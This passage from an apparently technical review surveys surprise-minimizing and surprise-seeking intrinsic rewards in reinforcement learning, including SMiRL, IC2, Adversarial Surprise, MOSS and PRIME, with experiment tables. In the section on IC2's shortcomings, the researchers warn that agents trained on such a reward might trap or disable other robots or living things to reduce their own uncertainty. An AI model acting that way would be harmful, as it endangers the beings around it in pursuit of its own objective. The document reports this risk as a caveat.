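| What the agent does | Entropy of observations | Average entropy of belief | Entropy of pooled beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in the empty room | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Watches the jumping particle | 2 | 0 | 2 |
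| Learns the fixed order, then leaves | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Stops the particle | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent scored on its observations does equally well in the long run by hiding and by stopping the particle. But it has to see the particle to stop it, and seeing it is surprising, so the agent hides. An agent scored on its current belief does equally well by watching the particle and by stopping it. Only an agent scored on the entropy of its pooled beliefs does better by stopping the particle than by doing anything else in the table.

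Rhinehart and colleagues drew partly on Maxwell's demon, a thought experiment in physics. The demon watches gas molecules and opens or closes a door between two chambers until the molecules have gathered on one side. The sorted gas can then do work. The demon needs information to sort the gas, and sorting it gives the demon control. The researchers therefore expected an agent that minimized the entropy of its beliefs to gain both information and control. They acknowledge that they use the analogy informally.

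### How IC2 works

The agent, IC2 (intrinsic control via information capture), receives only camera images, not the true state. It represents its beliefs with a latent state-space model, a set of neural networks that turns the history of images and actions into a probability distribution over the latent state, which is an internal summary of the world. IC2's latent state has 16 variables with 16 possible values each. The model also predicts the next latent state from the current one and the agent's action, and it reconstructs the current image from the latent state. Training maximizes a lower bound on the log-probability of the images. This bound is the negative of the variational free energy. Ideally, the model keeps a belief about the goat while the goat is out of view, because this helps it predict what the agent will see on turning back.

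Training repeats the following steps.

1. An exploration policy acts for 20 episodes, and a control policy acts for another 20.
2. The latent state-space model trains on a record of all the episodes so far.
3. The exploration policy learns to visit situations that the model predicts badly.
4. The program averages the control policy's beliefs within each episode to estimate q̄, starting afresh each time as SMiRL does.
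5. The control policy learns to increase the reward −D(qₜ‖q̄), which is highest when the current belief matches the average belief.

The exploration policy is necessary because an agent has no reason to control something that its model leaves out. An agent that has never observed a moving particle could stay where it is and remain certain about everything. The exploration reward depends on how much seven versions of the dynamics model disagree about the next latent state, which approximates how much the model would learn from visiting that state. The control policy doesn't train on the data collected this way and benefits only because the model represents the environment better.

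In SMiRL's HauntedHouse, the agent also needed a novelty bonus before it found the safe room. IC2 separates the motives for familiarity and novelty, so the control policy doesn't have to balance them in a single reward.

Rhinehart and colleagues also trained control policies on other rewards built from the same beliefs. "Niche creation" rewards a belief for being probable under q̄, which amounts to applying SMiRL to beliefs instead of observations. "Certainty" rewards low belief entropy, and "information gain" rewards observations that change the model's predicted belief. IC2's reward is the niche-creation reward plus the entropy of the current belief. The entropy term is meant to encourage the agent to explore and perhaps find a broader niche.

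A drawback of the added entropy is that the IC2 formula doesn't rule out hiding, as long as the agent remains equally ignorant throughout. In the example with four cells, an agent in the empty room might always think the particle is equally likely to be in any of them. Its current belief would then equal its average belief, so its IC2 reward would be 0, the highest possible value. An agent that stops the particle also earns 0. Under niche creation, stopping the particle still earns 0, but the ignorant agent earns −2. Whether an agent hides under IC2 in practice depends on what it learns during training.

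### TwoRoom and the 3D environments

The TwoRoom environment tests the dark-room objection. It has an empty room next to one with moving particles, which start each episode in random places. The agent can move, do nothing, or "tag" a particle in view, which stops it permanently. The small version has 5 by 5 cells and two particles, and the agent sees the 3 by 3 area around it. The large version has 15 by 15 cells and five particles, and the agent sees a 5 by 5 area. Episodes last 100 steps.

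Two other environments use a first-person view. In one, the agent shares a large room with a bouncing box and can freeze it or trap it against a wall. In the other, the Doom task DefendTheCenter, the agent stands in the middle of a circular arena and can only turn or shoot while monsters approach.

Rhinehart and colleagues trained each method without a task reward, three times for five million steps, and tested each trained agent on 50 episodes. The "oracle" in the TwoRoom and box environments was a script with access to the location of everything, and the oracle in Doom had learned from the true task reward.

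| Reward | Particles stopped, small TwoRoom | Particles stopped, large TwoRoom | Time box was captured | Monsters killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC2 | 95% | 58% | 73% | 28.2 |
| Niche creation plus information gain | 92% | 67% | 84% | 0.0 |
| Niche creation | 50% | 0% | 39% | 10.0 |
| Certainty | 6% | 0% | 29% | 7.2 |
| Information gain | 0% | 26% | 57% | 0.2 |
| SMiRL on observations | 25% | 11% | 46% | 7.6 |
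| Random actions | 61% | 27% | 54% | 14.2 |
| Oracle | 98% | 89% | 95% | 28.0 |

The SMiRL agent often hid in the empty room and left the particles moving. In the small version, it stopped 25% of them, while an agent acting at random stopped 61%. It is less clear that the SMiRL agent avoided looking at the particles. In the small version, an average of 27% of them were in its view, almost the same as the random agent's 28%. In the large version, it had 9% in view and the random agent had 14%. The low share of stopped particles is better evidence that minimizing surprise made the agent worse at controlling its surroundings than the random agent.

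The information-gain agent kept 55% of the particles in view in the small TwoRoom and stopped none of them. In Doom, it turned until a monster was close and then swung its view back and forth with the monster in the centre. The monster moved unpredictably, so watching it kept providing new information, and shooting it would have stopped that. But in the box environment and the large TwoRoom, this agent controlled objects about as often as the random one did, so it clearly watched without interfering in only two of the four tests.

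IC2 came close to the oracle in the small TwoRoom and matched it in Doom, where it typically turned in one direction and shot the monsters it met. In the box environment, it usually walked up to the box and froze it. The agent with niche creation plus information gain more often trapped the box against the wall without freezing it, so the box kept bouncing between the wall and the agent. Rhinehart and colleagues suggest that this agent let the box keep moving because the movement still provided information. An agent's IC2 reward fell as it approached the box to trap it and rose once the box was trapped, so trapping the box increases total reward only if the episode lasts long enough.

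The result for niche creation does not fit the theory well. Niche creation comes closest to rewarding low entropy of pooled beliefs, but its agent stopped half of the particles in the small TwoRoom and none in the large one, where it almost never saw them. It had the bouncing box in view 1% of the time. In Doom, it shot the monsters it could see and then turned left and right over the area it had just cleared. An agent can therefore look away even when its reward depends on beliefs. The certainty agent also did not behave as predicted. It should have watched the particles in the small TwoRoom, but it had only 1% of them in view.

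A learned model may explain both failures. Training rewards the model for explaining images, and a particle that is rarely in view affects few images. The model can then be too certain about that particle, so the agent has little reason to check on it. Rhinehart and colleagues think IC2 did better because its entropy term encouraged it to seek out surprising monsters. Both of their successful rewards add a within-episode bonus to niche creation. The experiments therefore support combining stability with some form of exploration more than they support minimizing the entropy of pooled beliefs alone.

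### What IC2 assumes and where it falls short

IC2 can control only what its model represents. In the large TwoRoom, it stopped 58% of the particles, and the entropy of their positions over an episode was 3.13, compared with 3.40 under random actions and 1.02 under the oracle. The agent reduced entropy much less than the share of stopped particles suggests, possibly because it found many of them late. The model had to track five particles through an area much larger than the agent's view, and Rhinehart and colleagues acknowledge that IC2 depends on how well such models represent uncertainty.

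Once the agent has stopped every particle, the busy room is as still as the empty one, and the agent can earn its reward by staying inactive. It has created its own dark room, whereas the SMiRL agent found an existing one. This is progress if the aim is to learn how to find and control things, but IC2 still doesn't give the agent a preference for a lively world.

That indifference matters more when the moving things are alive. Rhinehart and colleagues warn that several robots trained on such a reward in the same place would probably learn to trap or disable one another, because each makes the others' future less certain. Without safeguards, an agent might also learn to trap or destroy living things near it, unless it estimated that cooperation would reduce its future uncertainty more. The fence around the goat is a mild version of the same solution. A designer who wants the agent to leave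 the goat free has to add that preference, because a wandering goat only lowers the agent's reward.

### Later work on rewarding beliefs

Agents that seek variety can also exploit a limited view. *How to Explore with Belief* (Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a rescue robot that should search unknown ground for an injured person. If the robot is rewarded for varied observations, it can stay where it is and point its camera in every direction. Zamboni and colleagues therefore reward variety in the states the robot believes it has visited. The robot can then raise its reward by making itself less sure where it is, a problem they call hallucination, so they subtract a penalty for the entropy of its beliefs.

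The formula for pooled beliefs shows that a suitable penalty turns their score into roughly the average of D(qₜ‖q̄), which is IC2's reward with the sign reversed. Removing belief entropy from the score means that a variety-seeking agent gets no reward for ignorance. It also means that a surprise minimizer gets no penalty for ignorance, so an agent hiding in the empty room could earn a perfect IC2 reward.

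In *Learning to Explore Hidden Kinematics for Articulated Object Manipulation*, Liu, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open doors and drawers that may look alike but move differently. The robot starts with 200 hypotheses about how the part moves and reweights them after each push or pull. They argue that rewarding low belief entropy or low surprise could let the robot keep collecting reward while standing still once it was certain. They instead reward the drop in entropy at each step, so the robot is rewarded for each piece of information only once.

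Without discounting, these drops add up over an episode to the robot's initial uncertainty minus its final uncertainty. The robot gets no reward for sitting still, but it also has no reason to do anything more once it knows how the door moves. Liu and colleagues therefore add a separate reward for opening the door. On 100 objects with altered handles or joints, their method succeeded 61.7% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier method. The comparison is between whole systems, so it does not isolate the effect of the entropy reward.

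Partial observation can also keep an active-inference agent close to a familiar place. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, simulated a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners. A source does not always hold food, and the agent can check only by standing on it. Moving and waiting both use energy, and an agent that runs out dies. The active-inference agents' only preference was to avoid running out of energy, and they mostly stayed around one source.

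The ambiguity term in expected free energy probably contributes to the agent's staying put. When the agent is on a food source, its reading of that source is reliable and its reading of the other is a coin flip, so ambiguity is 1 bit. Anywhere else, both readings are coin flips and ambiguity is 2 bits. To reach the far corner, the agent must cross seven of these more ambiguous cells, and ambiguity in the corner is no lower than where it started. An agent that stays put still has to keep itself fed, but it leaves half of its world unchecked.

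Mylonas and Moreno-Bote compared these agents with ones that maximize the variety of their future actions. The variety-seeking agents often switched between the two food sources, depending on their energy and their beliefs about the food. They also had a reason to stay alive, because an agent that has run out of energy has no more choices. Both kinds of agent planned with a complete description of how the grid worked, so the simulation does not test whether either would discover the second food source.

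## Agents that both seek and reduce surprise

A reward for familiar states can send an agent into a dark room, and a reward for surprising states can leave it watching static. Combining the two rewards is an obvious remedy, but simply adding them fails if both measure surprise against the same model m. With weights a and b,

a log m(x) − b log m(x) = (a − b) log m(x).

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Mixture of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* that a weighted sum of the two rewards still only minimizes or only maximizes surprise, depending on which weight is larger. (The SMiRL robot on the treadmill benefited from added curiosity because the two rewards used different models.) Several researchers have therefore made the agent alternate between periods of seeking surprise and periods of reducing it. Their methods differ mainly in what triggers the switch.

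### Two policies in one body

Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, let two policies take turns controlling the same agent.

1. The Explore policy acts for a fixed number of steps.
2. The Control policy takes over and earns the SMiRL reward, log m(x), for each observation x, where m is a density model fitted to the episode so far. Only the second half of its turn counts, so it can accept some early surprise to reach a calmer place.
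3. The Explore policy receives the negative of Control's total, credited to the last step of its own turn.
4. The policies keep alternating until the episode ends.

The Explore policy therefore tries to maximize, and the Control policy to minimize, the average of

−Σ log m(xₜ),

where the sum runs over Control's turn. Explore gains nothing from surprises during its own turn. It does well only by handing over the agent in a situation that Control can't quickly calm down.

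In the two-room example, suppose each observation carries 3 bits of surprise in the lively room and 0 in the dark room, and Control's turn lasts 32 steps, of which the last 16 are scored. If Explore leaves the agent ten steps from the dark room, Control gets there before scoring begins and accumulates no scored surprise. If Explore leaves it 24 steps away, Control makes seven scored observations in the lively room and accumulates 21 bits. Explore should therefore take the agent as far from the dark room as it can, and Control should learn to get back faster or to prevent the trip.

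### A formal dark room

Fickinger and colleagues also give the dark room a mathematical definition. They assume that each observation can come from only one state. An observation then leaves no uncertainty about the state, so H(S|X) is zero and the entropy of the observations splits into

H(X) = H(S) + average of h(s),

where h(s) is the entropy of the observations the agent can receive in state s. A dark room is any state where h(s) is as small as it gets anywhere in the environment.

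An agent that minimizes H(X) settles in one dark room. An agent that maximizes H(X) also fails to explore properly, because it does best by spending time in each state s in proportion to 2 to the power h(s), with h in bits. In the two-room example, the dark room has weight 1 and the lively room has weight 8, so the agent spends eight ninths of its time in the lively room. If the lively room instead contained a screen of 100 random black or white dots, its weight would be 2¹⁰⁰, and the agent would in effect never leave. Fickinger and colleagues use this calculation to explain why novelty-seeking methods such as RND get stuck at a noisy TV, although RND rewards prediction error, which isn't quite the same as entropy.

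Under this definition, every Tetris board counts as a dark room, even one stacked to the top. The agent sees the whole board, so each state produces exactly one observation and h(s) is zero everywhere. The definition covers noise in what the agent sees in a given state, but not the disorder that builds up over time, which is what made Tetris difficult for SMiRL.

### The coverage theorem

Fickinger and colleagues prove that their game makes the agent explore. They show that every state lies within T steps of some state that the agent visits with positive probability, where T is the length of Control's turn.

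In the proof, Control always ends its turn in a dark room, because it can reach one from any starting state and doing so minimizes the entropy of the final observation. All dark rooms have the same h(s), so Explore cannot raise the observation entropy by choosing a noisier final state. It can only increase the variety of dark rooms in which Control ends up, so it spreads the agent over all of them. If the dark rooms are dense enough, every state is close to a dark room.

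Most of the work is done by the assumption about where the dark rooms are. In the main text, every state must have a dark room at a distance of exactly T, where distance means the length of the shortest route that is certain to succeed, measured in the slower direction. Few environments have dark rooms spaced like that. The appendix replaces this with three conditions:

- every state has a dark room within distance T;
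- from every state, Control can be in a dark room at exactly step T with probability one;
- if the agent can get from a state to a dark room within T steps, it can also get back within T steps.

The "exactly T" requirement is harmless if the agent can reach the room early and wait there. The certainty requirement is harder to satisfy, since a passing car or a wandering enemy may block the way. The return condition excludes anything irreversible, such as falling off a cliff. The theorem also lets Explore start Control in any state, but a trained Explore policy can only start it in states it can reach during its own turn.

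The theorem's conclusion is also weaker than full exploration. Suppose a hall has 30 by 30 cells with one dark spot in the middle, and a turn lasts 32 steps. An agent that always finished on that spot would satisfy the theorem, because every corner is at most 30 steps away, but it would not have to visit any corner. Finally, the theorem assumes that an observation identifies the state. This excludes the simplest way to hide, which is to face a blank wall, because the agent would see the same thing in many places.

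### Four rooms and a locked door

Fickinger and colleagues tested the game in grid worlds with four rooms, some empty and others with lights that changed colour at random. The agent saw only a small window around itself. Over training, agents playing the adversarial game visited all four rooms, and they visited more rooms per episode than agents trained by other methods. Agents trained with RND stayed with the flashing lights. Agents trained with asymmetric self-play, in which one policy sets goals for a second policy to imitate or undo, also stayed there, because the second policy cannot reproduce a random pattern of lights. SMiRL agents stayed in the empty rooms or turned to face the wall.

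A smaller experiment shows how the competition develops. A door separated a noisy room from a dark one, and Control acted in the first and last of three 32-step turns. At first the agent moved at random. Control then learned to find the door and go into the dark room, as a SMiRL agent could. Explore responded by taking the agent back to the point in the noisy room farthest from the door. Control then began locking the door during its first turn, while the agent was in the dark room.

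Control's solution is a kind of dark room. Creating it takes more skill than walking through a door, and it reduces surprise for longer, but it also makes it harder for Explore to show the agent anything new. The theorem assumes that Explore can start Control's turn anywhere, and the environment fits that assumption less well as Control improves.

In another grid world, a switch stopped the lights from changing. SMiRL and the adversarial agents pressed it about equally often, while RND and asymmetric self-play did not learn to press it. The adversarial agents overtook SMiRL only when the researchers cleared the density model after each pair of turns instead of after each episode. Fickinger and colleagues think this removed the agents' incentive to return to places that were merely familiar, and so made it more worthwhile to reduce entropy where they were.

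The Doom and Atari results depend less on small, purpose-built worlds. In the Doom game TakeCover, the adversarial agents covered every position along the wall within the first 1,000 training steps, while RND missed both ends and SMiRL missed the right-hand end. When agents trained without any game reward on TakeCover and four Atari games (Assault, Berzerk, Freeway and Space Invaders), the adversarial agents scored highest in every game except Freeway, where SMiRL did best.

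SMiRL did badly in the other Atari games because its agents hid from the enemies. Assault and Space Invaders (−8.3) should have suited the method, since both are unstable by the relative entropy gap in *SMiRL*. But a negative gap did not predict skilled play, because an agent can also lower its entropy by hiding.

### Letting a bandit choose

Adversarial Surprise uses a fixed schedule, so an agent spends as much time reducing surprise in a quiet maze as in a chaotic environment. Adriana Hugessen and colleagues, including Berseth, wanted the agent to find out which objective suits its environment. In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, a bandit algorithm chooses the objective. Bandit algorithms repeatedly choose among options with unknown rewards, favouring those that have given high rewards and those they have rarely tried. Before each episode,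 the algorithm chooses whether the agent's reward will be log m(s) or −log m(s), and the policy receives that choice as part of its input.

The bandit needs a payoff that does not depend on a task reward. Hugessen and colleagues use

f = |H(agent) − H(random)| / H(random),

where H(agent) is the entropy of the density model at the end of the episode and H(random) is the average for an agent that acts at random. A random agent does not respond to anything it sees, so they reason that a large departure from its entropy, in either direction, is a sign of control.

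The table shows what the bandit chose in four environments, with five training runs in each. In Maze, the agent looks for a single exit in a static grid. In Butterflies, it can catch butterflies that move at random, and each one it catches stops adding disorder.

| Environment | Bigger departure from random | Bandit's choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Maximizing | Maximize | Finds the exit consistently |
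| Butterflies, 10 × 10 | About equal | Maximize | Avoids butterflies |
| Butterflies, 32 × 32 | Minimizing | Minimize | Catches more than half |
| Tetris | Minimizing | Minimize | Survives all 200 steps |

The pure minimizer in Maze stood still, which is the simplest case of the dark-room problem. The adaptive agent avoided this because a random walker in a small static maze already sees little variety. Standing still could lower the entropy only slightly, while exploring could raise it a lot.

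However, whether the bandit avoids the dark room depends on the comparison with the random agent. In the two-room example, entropy was 2.5 bits for the random agent, 0 for an agent that sits in the dark and 3.17 for a novelty-seeker. The bandit's payoff would be 1.00 for minimizing surprise and only 0.27 for maximizing it, so the agent would go to the dark room. With a table of probabilities, where entropy cannot fall below zero, maximizing wins only if the random agent's entropy is less than half of what a maximizer can reach. The bandit therefore helps an agent avoid dark rooms in worlds that are already quiet, but leads it into them in lively worlds that have a quiet corner.

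### When the random agent is already good

In the small Butterflies map, the random agent caught most of the butterflies by bumping into them, and the adaptive agent learned to avoid them. Hugessen and colleagues examined this further by varying the number of butterflies on the large map. With very few butterflies, the adaptive agent minimized surprise and caught nearly all of them. At low and medium densities, it oscillated between minimizing and maximizing surprise. At the highest densities, it maximized surprise and avoided the butterflies.

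The bandit rewards the agent for being unlike a random agent, so where random behaviour happens to do the task well, the bandit favours doing the opposite. As an invented example, suppose the entropy is 100 with every butterfly free and 20 with every butterfly caught. If butterflies are scarce and the random agent catches few, its entropy might be 90. Catching them all then gives a payoff of 0.78, and avoiding them gives 0.11. If butterflies are dense and the random agent catches most, its entropy might be 30. The task is the same, but catching them all now gives 0.33, and avoiding them gives 2.33.

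Avoiding dozens of butterflies in a crowded field takes skill, and by the paper's definition the agent is in control, but controlling entropy is not the same as succeeding at the task. The paper concludes that the adaptive agent earns high rewards in all of these purpose-built environments, which is hard to reconcile with the results on the small map.

The researchers also ran MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games not chosen with entropy in mind. The bandit again found the direction with the larger change in entropy. In Freeway and Breakout, the agents played about as well as agents trained on the score. In Space Invaders, Seaquest and Asterix, an agent trained on the score ended up with about the same entropy as one acting at random, so entropy had little to do with the task and no rule for switching between more and less of it can help much.

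### Two results for Freeway

The two groups' findings conflict only in the original Atari version of Freeway. In the game, the player moves a chicken across a busy road and scores a point for each crossing.

| | Fickinger and colleagues | Hugessen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Result for the pure minimizer | Best of five methods | Zero |
| Learning algorithm | PPO | DQN |
| Density model | Gaussian for each pixel of four frames, shrunk to 20 × 20 | Gaussian for each pixel |
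| Training runs | Best three of six, or five | Five |

Fickinger and colleagues explain their result by saying that low entropy in Freeway goes with staying alive and not being hit by cars. This explains why the chicken would stay safe but not why it would score, since a chicken that never leaves the kerb is also safe and scores nothing. The traffic moves regardless of what the player does, but a motionless chicken keeps its own few pixels constant, and a Gaussian model gives constant pixels a high reward. The dark-room argument therefore predicts a score of zero.

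So it is the high score that needs explaining, and part of the explanation may be how the runs were counted. The caption of the Atari plots gives five runs, but the appendix says that the researchers ran six for each method and compared the top three "as a measure of the best-case performance". Picking the best runs raises every method's score, but it helps most when a method's results vary widely between runs. Suppose each run has a one-in-three chance of learning to cross the road and otherwise scores zero. The best three of six would then average 63% of the full score, though the true average is 33%. A separate set of five runs would all score zero about 13% of the time.

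The choice of algorithm, PPO or DQN, could matter as well. The chicken covers so few pixels that it may affect the reward much less than the traffic does. The policy could then settle on almost any behavior, including holding the joystick forward, which scores well in Freeway without any dodging, and the two algorithms might settle on different behaviors. This is a guess, because neither group ran the other's version. Until someone does, the Freeway score in the adversarial experiments is poor evidence that minimizing surprise teaches an agent to cross a road.

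The adaptive agent scored slightly higher than the pure maximizer in Freeway and solved the game more often. Hugessen and colleagues take this as a hint that mixing the objectives produces behaviour that neither objective produces alone. The evidence is weak, because the margin was small and there were only five runs.

### Switching at half-time

Zhao and colleagues' agent, MOSS, follows a simple schedule, maximizing surprise in the first half of every episode and minimizing it in the second. A single network handles both halves. Its input includes a list of random numbers, called a skill, which are all positive in the first half and all negative in the second, so the network can learn separate behaviours for the two objectives instead of averaging them.

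MOSS measures surprise differently from SMiRL. It looks up the k most similar transitions (pairs of successive states) in a sample of its past experience, and the reward is

±log(1 + average distance to those k transitions),

with a plus sign in the first half of the episode and a minus sign in the second. MOSS is otherwise almost identical to Contrastive Intrinsic Control (CIC), an earlier method that only maximizes.

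The main test used three simulated robots. Each agent trained for two million steps without a task reward and then for 100,000 steps on one of twelve tasks, with twelve runs per task. The table gives some of the scores after this second stage. For Adversarial Surprise, it shows the better of the two policies.

| Task | Adversarial Surprise | CIC | MOSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robot, walk | 675 | 914 | 942 |
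| Two-legged robot, run | 247 | 535 | 531 |
| Four-legged robot, walk | 353 | 460 | 635 |
| Four-legged robot, stand | 594 | 717 | 911 |

MOSS scored 6% higher than CIC across all twelve tasks, averaged over the middle half of the runs. It is odd that practice at reducing surprise helped, because the benchmark's worlds are static, and Zhao and colleagues call the result surprising. Before any task training, the minimizing skills were nearly useless to the four-legged robot. They scored 43 for walking and 110 for standing, while the maximizing skills scored 306 and 767. The minimizing skills' low scores are roughly what one would expect from a robot that had learned to keep still.

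In the ablations, performance was poor when both objectives shared the same range of skills, so giving each its own range matters. Minimizing surprise alone also did badly. Random disturbances to the two-legged robot's actions hurt CIC and left MOSS almost unaffected. But giving the maximizing objective 60% of each episode instead of half raised the robot's running score from 531 to 599. The benchmark favours exploration, and the minimizing objective seems to help in moderation, though the experiments do not isolate the reasons.

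In Doom, where enemies create plenty of disorder, MOSS outscored an agent that only minimized surprise, by 510 to 462 in DefendTheLine and by about 63,500 to 51,800 in TakeCover. The paper has no Doom scores for CIC, so it is unclear whether MOSS was better than an agent that only explores.

MOSS switches between seeking and reducing surprise at a fixed time, which is a crude rule. Zhao and colleagues motivate the method with a butler robot that mostly does routine chores but may one day have to put out a fire, yet MOSS would change its objective at the halfway point whether or not there was a fire. They also tried a version that switches when the agent becomes less certain about the value of the other mode. This version raised the four-legged robot's walking score from 635 to 758 and lowered its standing score from 911 to 869, but it needed tuning and extra computation, and they left it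 for later work.

### One reward that changes direction by itself

The surprise-maximizing part of these schemes is still vulnerable to the noisy-TV problem. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) compares several exploration rewards in a small world with a random display. A surprise reward never stops encouraging the agent to leave the display on, whereas a bonus based on visit counts shrinks as observations become familiar. The bonus for an observation already seen N times is 1/√(N + 1), which falls from 1 on the first sighting to 0.1 on the hundredth.

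*Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* builds on that difference and drops the switch altogether. Its agent, PRIME, has a single reward,

information gain − λ × noise,

where information gain is what the agent expects to learn about how the world works, noise is the uncertainty about the next state that would remain even if it knew everything, and λ is a weight. In unfamiliar territory the first term dominates and the agent explores. Once it knows the territory, the first term vanishes and it prefers actions with predictable results, so surprise minimization takes over without anyone scheduling it.

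The paper objects that switching between objectives changes the learning target even though the environment stays the same. This objection is weaker than it seems, since both the bandit's agent and MOSS receive the current objective as part of their input. PRIME does have the advantage of ignoring static it has already learned to model.

Whether PRIME avoids the dark room is less clear. The paper argues that the problem does not arise, because the agent has no incentive to limit itself to a few states, only to avoid noise. But once the agent has learned all there is to know about the two rooms, it will go to the dark room and stay there. The lively room contains 3 bits of noise per step and the dark room none, so with λ at 0.5 the agent scores −1.5 in the lively room and 0 in the dark room.

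The experiments used 10 × 10 versions of Maze and Butterflies, with fifteen runs per method. The Maze column gives the best success rate over any 20 consecutive episodes.

| Method | Butterflies caught per episode | Maze, best success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 2.29 | 0% |
| SMiRL | 2.71 | 1% |
| Disagreement | 1.72 | 100% |
| RND | 3.26 | 100% |
| PRIME | 3.47 | 79% |
| Trained on the task reward | 4.11 | 93% |

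Disagreement is a curiosity method that rewards the agent where several learned models make different predictions. SMiRL failed in Maze and Disagreement failed in Butterflies, as the argument for combining the two motives requires. But RND did well in both with its published settings, although it only seeks novelty. The pure maximizer in the bandit experiments avoided butterflies, so "seeking surprise" evidently covers different behaviours. The maximizer measures surprise against the current episode, and free butterflies keep that episode's observations varied. RND measures novelty against all of its training, and an untrained agent rarely sees a map with few butterflies left, so such a map earns a high reward. PRIME's own bonus is similar because it counts visits separately for each number of butterflies remaining.

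PRIME has not been compared directly with the bandit, MOSS or Adversarial Surprise. Its peak figures in the Maze also leave out a later decline. Every agent without a task reward eventually stopped going to the exit, and PRIME's success rate over the last 20 episodes was 4%. The agent trained on the task reward kept finding the exit in 14 of its 15 runs.

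## Robots rewarded for predicting their own sensors

SMiRL penalizes even predictable change, because its density model ignores the order of states. Some roboticists have instead rewarded robots for predicting their next sensor readings. Such a robot could keep moving without penalty as long as its movements had regular effects. But a robot that does nothing is usually even easier to predict, so these researchers also encountered the dark-room problem.

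### Why ordinary prediction error favours stillness

Ralf Der and colleagues introduced homeokinesis in 1999 as the moving counterpart of homeostasis. In *True autonomy from self-organized adaptivity*, Der and Liebscher explain why it was needed. Their robot's controller turns sensor readings into motor commands, and its model predicts the readings one step later. The robot adjusts its controller to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and actual readings. If the robot stands still in unchanging surroundings, its readings stay constant, so even a model that always predicts "no change" makes no error.

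They first worked around this by driving a Khepera, a miniature wheeled robot with infrared sensors, forward at a fixed speed and letting it control only its steering. The robot then had to steer skillfully to keep its readings constant. Within minutes it learned to follow a wall, because keeping a steady distance from it kept the readings steady. After a trainer had held a table tennis ball in front of it for a while, it learned to keep the ball there, even with a damaged front sensor. The fixed speed prevented idleness, much as the treadmill did for the SMiRL robot, but Der and Liebscher wanted the movement to arise by itself.

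### Running the model backwards

Suppose the robot's only reading is its own speed x. At each step the controller multiplies the speed by a gain c, and slip or friction adds a small disturbance ξ:

xₜ₊₁ = c·xₜ + ξ.

A model that knows c predicts c·xₜ, so its error is ξ² whatever c is. Reducing this error gives the robot no reason to move. Now let the model work backwards and reconstruct the earlier speed from the later one, x̂ₜ = xₜ₊₁/c. The squared difference between the reconstructed and the real earlier speed is called the time-loop error:

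F = (x̂ₜ − xₜ)² = ξ²/c².

The table uses a disturbance of 0.1.

| Gain c | A small movement | Ordinary error | Time-loop error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Halves at each step and dies out | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 1 | Persists | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | Doubles at each step | 0.01 | 0.0025 |

A robot that adjusts c to reduce the time-loop error therefore raises c. While c is below 1, the robot comes to rest after every disturbance. Once c passes 1, rest becomes unstable, and the next disturbance grows into movement in a random direction.

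Real motors have a top speed, so Der and Liebscher's controller passes its command y through a function that levels off at full speed, where y = 1. For small disturbances the error becomes

F = ξ²/[c(1 − y²)]².

Near top speed, 1 − y² shrinks and the error grows. With the same c, the error is about a hundred times larger at 95% of top speed than at rest. If the controller has no other adjustable parameter, the two effects balance at a gain of about 1.2, with the robot at about 65% of top speed. Der and Liebscher's controller also has an adjustable bias, which drifts against the current direction of travel, so the robot drives one way for a while and then reverses. When the robot hits an obstacle, the gap between commanded and actual speed jumps, learning speeds up, and the robot backs away almost immediately. Der and Liebscher report that it did not get stuck in corners.

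The square brackets contain the robot's sensitivity, meaning how strongly a small change in the current reading affects the next one. The time-loop error is the ordinary prediction error divided by the square of the sensitivity, so the robot can lower it by predicting better or by becoming more sensitive. Like expected free energy, it combines two incentives in one score, and the incentive to become more sensitive gets the robot moving. Homeokinesis therefore does not show that better prediction alone leads to activity. It also needs noise, which every physical robot has. If ξ were exactly zero, F would be zero for every gain and a robot at rest would stay at rest.

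### Dogs, snakes and wrestlers

In *Artificial Life from the Principle of Homeokinesis*, Der (2008) applied the method to simulated robots with many joints. The robots sensed only their own joint angles, so darkness would not have affected them. A simulated four-legged dog began with a controller too weak to lift its limbs. The controller's gain then rose, the legs began to move at random, and after about an hour the dog was jumping and hopping on its hind legs. When placed inside three concentric barriers, it eventually climbed over them, although it often turned back and its objective did not involve barriers.

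Two humanoid robots in a narrow arena ended up in something like a wrestling match. Der found that behaviour was much more varied where robots interacted than in static surroundings. When he gave a humanoid another network meant to preserve motion patterns, its repertoire shrank somewhat after 10 to 20 hours, and the remaining patterns lasted longer. The evidence consists of videos and descriptions, without counts or comparisons with other methods. It shows that the robots leave the resting state but gives little information about how varied or useful their movements are.

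*Information driven self-organization of complex robotic behaviors* (2013) later gave the approach a basis in information theory and avoided the matrix inversions that homeokinesis requires. In a system with two stable states, a bias parameter settles at zero if the information measure covers a very long time window, but keeps oscillating if the window is short. How much the system keeps changing therefore depends partly on the length of the window.

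### Evolving swarms that predict

In *Evolving Prediction Machines* (2014), Heiko Hamann kept the ordinary forward error but surrounded each robot with others. Hamann placed 20 simulated agents on a ring, where they could keep their direction or reverse but not stop. Each agent had two small neural networks, one that chose its actions and one that predicted its next sensor readings. An evolutionary algorithm copied and mutated the networks that predicted best. Four behaviours emerged. In two, the agents stayed in place by repeatedly reversing, either bunched together or spread out. In the other two, they kept moving, either as a flock or without reacting to each other. In a flock, an agent's readings stay steady because its neighbours travel with it, so accurate prediction does not always require staying in place.

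Kaiser and Hamann (2024), in *Innate Motivation for Robot Swarms by Minimizing Surprise*, describe the method at larger scale. A hundred simulated robots occupy a square grid whose opposite edges join. Each robot has 14 sensors, which register whether nearby cells are occupied, and at each step it either turns or moves one cell forward. All robots in a swarm share the same pair of networks, and the score is

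F = average of (1 − |p − s|),

where p is a prediction, s is the reading (0 or 1), and the average runs over all sensors, robots and time steps. If every prediction is 0 or 1, F is the share of correct predictions. The score differs from surprisal, which has no upper limit: here, a wrong prediction can cost at most 1.

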